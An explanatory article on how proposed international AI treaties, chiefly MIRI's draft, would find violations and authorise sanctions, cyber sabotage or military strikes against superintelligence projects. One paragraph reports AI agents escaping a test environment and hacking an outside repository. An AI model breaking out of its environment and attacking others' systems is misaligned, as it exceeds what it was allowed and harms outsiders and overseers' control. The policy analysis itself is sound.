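# Enforcement and the use of force in proposed international AI agreements

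## What it means to authorise or delegate enforcement

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between states about how they, and the companies under their laws, will develop or use the technology. Most proposed agreements deal with testing, shared standards and accident reporting. A few would let states, or a new international body, respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage of the violator's computers or military force. No AI agreement now in effect gives anyone a right to use force, but some of these proposals are already drafted as full legal texts. Because no police force stands above states, the proposals have to specify who may act against a violator and how far they may go.

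### From the rule to the penalty

Suppose states agree on a rule that nobody may train an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. (Researchers call each operation a FLOP and use the total to measure the scale of a training run.) Verification is the gathering of evidence about whether people follow the rule, for instance by visiting data centres, counting chips and reading electricity meters. Somebody must then judge whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and a judgement that it does is the finding of a violation. Enforcement consists of the measures that states or an international body then take to stop or punish the violation.

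In nuclear arms control, these jobs belong to different bodies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency's board of governors found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its inspection agreement, and reported the case to the UN Security Council the following February. The Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months after the finding. A developer could finish a large AI training run in less than fifteen months, so under an AI agreement a delay between stages could matter as much as a weakness in any one of them.

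### Obliging, recommending, authorising, delegating

A change of verb can alter what a clause does in law. Here are four invented clauses about a state that has broken the ceiling on training runs:

- *Oblige:* "Parties shall stop selling AI chips to that state."
- *Recommend:* "Parties should consider stopping such sales."
- *Authorise:* "Parties may disable the data centre in question."
- *Delegate:* "The Council shall decide what measures to take."

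Under the obligation, a party that keeps selling chips is itself in breach. The recommendation leaves the parties' legal positions roughly unchanged. A party that was free to stop selling is still free to do so, and one that had promised in a trade treaty to keep selling is generally still bound by that promise.

Authorisation is permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful, without a duty to do it. States do not need permission for measures that are already lawful, such as recalling an ambassador, so authorisation matters only for harsher ones, such as disabling a data centre on another state's territory. Because there is no duty to act, every party could hold the permission and none could use it, so the strength of an authorisation as a threat depends on how willing those states are to act.

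Delegation is the transfer of a power to decide or act from one body to another, which then exercises it with some discretion. The usual academic reference is "The Concept of International Delegation" (2008) by Curtis Bradley, a law professor, and Judith Kelley, a political scientist. They define international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states "to an international body to make decisions or take actions". This includes authority to do research, give advice or set an agenda, as well as authority to monitor, judge and enforce. A state can therefore delegate a good deal to an international body without delegating any enforcement, and most do.

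Under Bradley and Kelley's definition, states can delegate only to an international body. A treaty that let the United States or China strike a forbidden data centre on its own judgement would therefore authorise those states but delegate nothing. If a treaty council chose the target and willing states carried out the strike, the treaty would both authorise and delegate. Under authorisation alone, each authorised state decides case by case whether to act, whereas a government that delegates accepts in advance decisions that it cannot foresee and may dislike. It accepts more of them if the body's decisions are binding and its members are hard to control.

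A mandate is the text that sets out what an authorised actor may do, for what purpose, by what means and for how long. The invented clause about disabling a data centre would be a poor mandate because it leaves unclear whether "disable" includes using a missile as well as a computer virus, whether the power station that supplies the site is a permitted target, and when the permission ends.

### The outline of the UN Charter

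The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs, constrains any mandate for force. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force by one state against another, with two relevant exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action to maintain or restore international peace, once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression and considers that milder measures, such as sanctions, would not be enough or have already failed. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto such a decision. In the vocabulary above, UN members have delegated a power to the Council, which has no army and so in practice uses that power by authorising willing states to act. An unlawful training run does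 not fit easily under either exception, since it is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and the two states that lead in AI could each veto Council action.

### Why anyone proposes force for AI

Most treaties work without authorised or delegated enforcement. If one state breaks a trade agreement by raising a tariff, for example, its partner raises one in return. The harm is limited, money can make up for much of it, and the prospect of retaliation keeps most governments compliant most of the time.

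Those who want stronger enforcement powers in AI agreements think this logic fails for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a developer may be able to build ASI before anyone knows how to control it, that an uncontrolled system would cause damage beyond the country that built it, and that other states could not undo the result by retaliation or any other means. If so, a single violator anywhere could endanger everyone, whether or not its government had signed the agreement, and a penalty after the event would come too late. Enforcement would have to stop the project before it succeeded. Following this reasoning, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published an example agreement in November 2025 that would permit cyber, seizure or military measures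 against ASI projects.

Incidents in 2026 showed that developers can lose control of their AI systems in ways that harm outsiders, which was easier to doubt a few years ago. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, and similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. But those intrusions were limited, and they are not evidence that a loss of control would be irreversible. That claim rests only on theory and expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10%, while others think the scenario far-fetched.

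Even for someone who accepts every premise, air strikes would be justified only if the enforcers could identify the project in time, milder measures were inadequate, and the attack carried less risk than what it prevented. The last condition is hard to meet if the violator has nuclear weapons.

Many people outside MIRI also want some kind of enforcement. In September 2025 more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" on AI. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, they wanted the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but did not specify what the lines should be. With a few weeks of 2026 left, states had not agreed on the lines or the enforcement mechanisms.

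### What states had agreed by late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is binding. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, including to states outside Europe. Parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic institutions. Each must report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about the convention's meaning must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, but the convention contains no sanctions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It therefore largely excludes the systems over which states might one day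 consider using force.

The most prominent political initiative of 2026 was the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) It launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted the absence of the United States,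 China, Britain and France. Other leaders could still endorse the text after the launch.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability. Setting standards is part of making rules, and convening states might or might not lead to a finding that someone had broken them. The text would not give the institution power to declare a breach or punish one.

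The Call is a recommendation that binds nobody, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The leaders wrote only of standards and of enabling verification, which could mean that states inspect one another. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss financial site cash.ch, went further and described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. Støre did compare the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If the comparison holds, the body would inspect and report, and would leave any coercion to others.

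Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued against relying on a global agreement for enforcement. He told the German-language press that an agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion. According to cash.ch, he argued that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. His point is strong for companies inside a willing jurisdiction, since domestic courts and regulators already have powers that no AI treaty confers. But his remedy does not reach a government that runs the dangerous project itself or protects the company that does.

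Another declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", followed on 9 November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it together with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies committed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions regime.

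### The American and Chinese positions

Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration has the support of the two states whose companies build most of the leading models. At a meeting in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). On 22 September, the day after the launch of the Call, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

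Kratsios took the same message to the Security Council a day later. He argued that elected representatives should regulate for their own people and that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He still supported international dialogue. His argument is chiefly against delegation. A treaty that merely authorised its parties to act would create no regulator, although the phrase "globalist scheme" is loose enough to cover that too. The venue had some significance because the United States could veto any Council resolution authorising enforcement over AI.

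According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China did not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. But oversight is different from enforcement, and China could veto enforcement measures in the UN Security Council.

The two governments agreed to something much smaller. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump considers the word "artificial" misleading. This is his administration's new name for AI in general, not for the ASI that some people want to ban.

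Such a channel could still help to prevent a wrong accusation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argued that if AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. How much the channel would help depends largely on details that were unsettled, including what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet when he described the plans on 10 November, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

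Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. Those restrictions put pressure on China, but they are one state's policy towards a rival and do not enforce any rule both have accepted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

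## What the draft agreements would allow

In November 2025, MIRI published an example agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is the fullest attempt so far to write enforcement by force into an AI treaty. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning behind them and on historical precedents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt anything like it.

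Much of what AI companies now do every day would violate the underlying rules. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods and chips.

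An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and track chips. Most of the enforcement provisions are in Article XI, on disputes, and Article XII, on Protective Actions. Article XV, on withdrawal, extends enforcement to states that leave.

### Article XI: the Council's powers

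Article XI begins with a complaint. A party that suspects another of cheating, or of misusing force under the agreement, notifies that party and the Council, and the accused government has five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant may ask the Council to look into it, possibly by means of a short-notice inspection. Should the Council determine that there was a violation, it can:

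- require additional monitoring of the violator's AI activities, or restrictions on them;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take Protective Actions.

An order to accept monitoring or hand over chips obliges the violator to comply, even if nobody can force it to. The other parties, however, are only asked to impose sanctions or take Protective Actions, and they could decline without breaking the agreement.

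The consensus requirement makes even these powers hard to use against the strongest members. Either of the two governments on the Council, China and the United States, can block a decision, and the voting rules do not require a member to recuse itself when it is accused. Each could therefore veto a finding against itself. Smaller parties would not have this protection. Article XI does not cover states outside the agreement, because it deals only with one party's complaint about another.

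Scher and colleagues borrowed much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and they suggest that the Council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The convention is more restrictive than their draft. It lets the conference of all member states, rather than a small council, recommend collective measures, which must conform to international law, and it does not authorize one member to bomb another's chemical plant.

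### Article XII: force by a single party

A state can use force under Article XII without a decision under Article XI or any other prior collective decision. Article XII authorises Protective Actions where there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of the agreement's main rules. The target may be a party, a non-party or a private group. Any member, not only the United States or China, may decide for itself that the evidence is credible and that an attack is necessary and proportionate, and may then carry out the attack.

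If the Council considered a case and declined to recommend Protective Actions, each party could still take them, because no clause withdraws the permission it already holds. Scher and colleagues hope that governments would wait for a ruling, and they set short deadlines partly for that reason. They add that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security, which is probably true of great powers. But a treaty can at least make such action a violation, and this one would let the state claim to be acting within the rules.

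Protective Actions are meant to be a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", governments have to try other approaches first, such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, though the appeal does not have to succeed. The exception is also wide, because the case for Article XII rests on the idea that ASI could arrive too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A government that believed this about a particular project could easily call the situation time-sensitive.

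The acting state may, among other things, sabotage AI development through cyber operations, intercept or seize chip clusters, use military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physically disable facilities that directly support the work. It must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the operation as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims, and it may not annex land or occupy it permanently.

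### An operation from start to finish

Suppose one party comes to believe, from satellite images and an informant, that a non-party has turned an aluminium smelter into a secret data centre and is training a model there far above the limit. (Smelters draw about as much electricity as large data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting them.) Because the suspect is outside the agreement, the party cannot file a complaint under Article XI. It imposes sanctions, appeals to the Security Council, learns that a veto is likely, and disables the site's power supply with a cyberattack.

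The acting state must publish a Protective Action Statement at the start of the operation or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit the state to stop once those conditions are met. A government that wanted to keep a cyberattack secret could delay the statement for a long time by arguing that security did not yet permit it.

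The acting state must end the operation without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, if the relevant chips or equipment are verified to have been surrendered or destroyed, or if the state itself decides that the threat has passed. The coalition has a stronger role in ending an operation than in starting one.

Other parties promise in advance not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an operation within the article's conditions is neither an act of aggression nor a justification for using force. A government that signed would therefore be promising not to retaliate for some attacks on its own territory, although if attacked it would probably dispute that the conditions applied. The target in the smelter example never made this promise, so it is not bound by it. A non-party,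 which may have allies, keeps whatever right of self-defence it had before.

The Executive Council then reviews the operation. If it finds that the action was not necessary, proportionate or properly targeted, it can use its Article XI powers against the state that acted, for example by calling for sanctions. The consensus rule also applies here, so the United States and China could each block a finding against its own operations. The owner of the smelter could not file a complaint because it is not a party to the agreement.

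### Article XV: leaving the agreement

Article XII can still apply to a state that has withdrawn. Article XV lets a party leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula from older arms control treaties. During that year, the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must send its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad into Council-approved custody, or make them permanently inoperable. After it has left, it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working on ASI.

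For the United States or China, that would mean giving up the hardware behind one of its most important industries, under the supervision of a Council that includes its main rival. Neither seems likely to do so during a dispute serious enough to make it leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They mention stricter options, such as kill switches that would let each country disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

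They cite North Korea as a precedent for pursuing a state after it withdraws. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006, though they concede that the consequences did not stop its nuclear programme. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself gave members no right to attack North Korea.

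### Why the power is explicit

Arms control treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues considered doing the same but chose to make it explicit, for two reasons. They regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better when every government knows what could follow from an attempt to build ASI. They also argue that an explicit clause can help prevent misuse by describing when force is acceptable.

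The second argument has some merit. When Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, neither government published a justification or submitted to a review. Article XII would require both. But the statement, the stopping rules and the review all come after the decision to attack. Before that, the safeguards are standards that the attacker applies to itself. Explicit permission would also allow a government that wants to attack for other reasons to cite the treaty.

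The other precedents in the notes include UN sanctions on Iran, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They are good evidence that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but in none of these cases had treaty parties agreed beforehand that any one of them could attack.

Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, instead compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, which he calls a key frame for understanding it. He points to former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why parties would tolerate each other's operations, but it fits less well when the target is a member of the coalition.

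MIRI's 2026 publications did not change the articles. The conference version of the paper, published in July (Scher et al., 2026), refers readers to the original for the treaty text. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest, restates the November articles but makes Article XII sound a little stricter. In the digest, states must refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. The draft calls force a last resort but requires only that other approaches come first.

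### The September 2025 draft

MIRI's earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters said they were "not well-versed in international law" and offered the text as an illustration. Articles XI, XII and XV are much the same as in the November version, but the institutions around them are very different.

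The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Every party would have one vote in its Conference of the Parties, which would elect ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. Because the Executive Council would decide by majority, the United States or China could lose a vote on whether it had broken the treaty or misused force. Under the September version of Article XII, the Executive Council would have to report each Protective Action to the Conference, where any party could raise the matter. The November draft includes neither the Conference nor the reporting requirement.

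Under the September draft, any party could block an amendment to the main text by objecting. The November draft lets amendments take effect by consensus of the Council alone, so the United States and China could together widen Article XII for every party.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that no agreement is viable without the United States and China and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They also wanted each country to give up as little autonomy as possible. The change probably makes the text easier for those two governments to accept, but harder for others.

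One clause in the September definitions would make force easier to justify, because anyone who exceeds the training limits without the agency's permission is presumed to be trying to create ASI. Evidence of an oversized training run would then satisfy the test of aim in Article XII, whatever the developer intended. Under both the September draft and its successor, a single state may attack without prior approval and face a review afterward.

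### Proposals that stop short of force

Most other proposals are much milder. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists ideas that governments brought to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, including global principles from Britain, a UN convention from Türkiye, and mandatory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore. The list includes no penalties for violators. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, recommended binding national laws, along with IAEA-style verification for only the most capable systems.

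Other authors would rely on trade. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs article, Robert Trager (2026) called for a new international body to set AI standards. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, on the Bulgarian site Actualno, the body would certify states that wrote its standards into law and encourage trade in AI technology only among those states. It would not send inspectors into companies. Trager's models include the Financial Action Task Force, which puts countries with weak money-laundering controls on grey and black lists. Banks then cut their business with those countries, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply the task force's standards.

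Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to apply similar pressure to companies. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they would require testing before release and independent audits for access to these countries' combined markets. Both schemes could start without the United States or China. But those two countries supply most of the leading models, so cutting off a supplier might hurt the countries imposing the penalty more than the supplier.

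Another approach is to make violations physically harder. In an interview with Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday described a pause of perhaps ten years during which manufacturers would make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 proposal from the campaign group PauseAI, would also use the chip supply chain to halt training. Hardware limits would leave enforcers less to do, but someone would still have to deal with any factory that kept making the old chips and with the many already in use.

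The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Those risks include loss of control, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. The technical body in the MIRI draft can similarly order a pause in a training run that shows worrying results, but unlike the treaty, the MIRI draft also permits an attack if the order fails.

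Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has worked on several versions of a ban. In 2023 he and Akash Wasil published a treaty text that set a global cap on training compute and left enforcement to an agency that states had still to negotiate. *A Narrow Path*, which he wrote with others in 2024, added plans for an international commission and a tribunal. His June 2026 essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published by Persuasion, calls for a prohibition that each member would enforce at home. If anyone outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with "export controls, sanctions, or intelligence cooperation". Miotti neither mentions force nor rules it out, but he remarks that the size of the AI industry makes "potential intervention" possible.

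| Proposal | Who decides | Measures | Against whom | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | A standards body | Less trade in AI technology | States without certification | Public standards |
| LaForge and Orr, in PYMNTS | Middle powers | Loss of market access | AI companies | Tests and independent audits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A network of safety institutes | Pause in development | Developers above a compute threshold | Audits |
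| Miotti's June 2026 essay | Members of the agreement | Export controls, sanctions, intelligence cooperation | Anyone outside the group | None described |
| MIRI draft, Article XI | Council, by consensus | Required monitoring or surrender of hardware; calls for sanctions; recommended Protective Actions | Parties | Veto of each Council member |
| MIRI draft, Article XII | Any single party | Cyber, seizure or military action | Parties, non-parties and private actors | Later Council review, by consensus |
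| September 2025 draft, Article XII | Any single party | The same | The same | Later Council review, by majority, with a report to all parties |

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends partly on what each government would gain by cheating. If a state does better by racing ahead whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement will not last without some penalty for cheating. If each state prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, reliable verification may be enough. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel in Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, therefore emphasises limits on frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit.

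Scher and colleagues call the race to ASI "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory, but their Article XII keeps force in reserve for governments that wrongly expect to benefit from ASI. The case for Article XII therefore depends on how many capable governments would still make that mistake after the United States and China had stopped. In late 2026 neither country had accepted a limit on its own training runs, so there was little evidence either way.

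## Who decides that a violation has occurred

Enforcement begins when someone with the authority to do so finds that a state has broken the agreement. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council makes this finding, but under Article XII any single party can. A mistaken finding could lead to an attack on a lawful data centre, while a missed violation could let a dangerous project finish.

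### States, councils and courts

The fastest method is for each state to judge for itself. It need not share its intelligence or wait for a vote, but it rules on its own accusation. On 14 April 2018, American, British and French forces struck sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma and before international inspectors had visited it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have asked for a short-notice inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The inspectors later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack, so the three governments were probably right about the main point, but nobody outside those governments could check this before the strikes.

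At the IAEA, inspectors report the facts, and the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, decides whether they amount to non-compliance. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, so no member has a veto. The statute also requires the Board to report any non-compliance to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as clear and automatic in theory.

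In practice the Board has a lot of discretion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counted six findings of non-compliance since 1991 and noted that the agency still had no accepted definition of non-compliance. South Korea and Egypt had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board considered these breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson attributes the failures partly to poor training and weak national regulators, which may well justify the Board's restraint. But without a definition, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Board is being lenient or showing favouritism.

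Judges are more independent than a board of governments, and they have to give reasons, but they are slow. In 1987 and 1988 the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms, claiming self-defence after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. Iran sued. In 2003, fifteen years after the second American attack, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for either incident, and called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A standing panel of experts with a deadline of a few days could be much faster, but governments would have to share their intelligence with it.

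### The MIRI draft's procedure

The MIRI draft combines the first two methods and gives no role to a court. Under Article XI, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. The draft allows five days for the explanation itself, compared with ten in the Chemical Weapons Convention and two in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force. The test-ban treaty asks states to seek clarification first "whenever possible", but lets them request an inspection without doing so (Open Nuclear Network, 2024).

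The MIRI draft also lets a party request a challenge inspection directly, if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities". If the Executive Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

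Getting the Council's agreement is the difficult step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty would require 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour. The MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to approve, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Article III requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions", which lets either founding member block a finding against itself. The draft does not define "proactive", and a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and falls outside the rule. With two members this would change little, since a majority would still require both votes.

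Requiring the accused country to stand aside, the usual remedy for a judge's conflict of interest, would leave its main rival as the only judge, which neither government would accept. Adding members to the Council would not help as long as it decides by consensus, because each new member would get a veto. Delegating findings to the Coalition Technical Body would not help either, because Article III lets each Council member veto that body's decisions too. An outside panel would remove the veto, as would a larger council that votes by majority, as in the September 2025 draft.

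Under Article X, the United States and China would each still run their own verification effort and have access to everything the technical body learns. Either could become convinced that the other was cheating but be unable to get a finding from the Council. Its remaining option within the agreement would be Article XII, the procedure with the fewest checks, even though a dispute between two nuclear powers is the most dangerous the agreement could face.

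### A training run against the clock

The draft's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a large cluster of chips could break the training limit before they expire. The time a training run needs is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 chip can perform about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so for 10,000 of them to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes:

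10²⁴ ÷ (10⁴ × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁵ seconds, or about 2.9 days.

If another government complained on the day the run began, the developer would pass the limit about two days before its own government had to provide an explanation. The 16 chips that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would need about five years to reach the same limit.

These figures assume that the developer uses 16-bit arithmetic, runs its chips at about 40% of their theoretical speed and devotes them to a single run without long interruptions. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater could compute faster, using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the theoretical speed, and reaching 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 chips would need two years and 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours.

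The same number of newer chips would reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them would take about 1.3 days. The five years would not change, because the draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents and would allow only about seven B200s outside monitoring. But a B200 site could match the total speed of an H100 site while being smaller and using less electricity, which would make it harder to find.

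The comparison with the five-day deadline makes the procedure look worse than it is. A party can request a challenge inspection immediately, and if both Council members agreed the same day, inspectors could enter the site after 24 hours. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would also be a violation before any training began, because the draft requires parties to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. The best time to detect such a site is during the months it takes to build and equip.

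A training run can pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without creating ASI. DeepSeek's V3 model passed it without catastrophe. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same 10,000 chips would take more than nine months. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and better training methods keep lowering the amount. Enforcers therefore would not know whether they had months to act after a run passed the limit, or very little time.

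### Iran in 2025 and Iraq in 2003

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. Nineteen states voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and eleven abstained, according to MyJoyOnline. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

The IAEA resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, which the agency had linked to a programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it had no power to authorise an attack. It left the required report to the Security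 Council for later. The sequence does not show that the finding caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. But it does show that when a finding is meant to start a diplomatic process, a government that has already decided to attack can do so before that process takes place.

The Board did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China opposed the report, and since both have vetoes in the Security Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called action there unlikely. By then Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than a year. The agency could not say how much of Iran's highly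 enriched uranium had survived, so it knew less about the material than before the attack.

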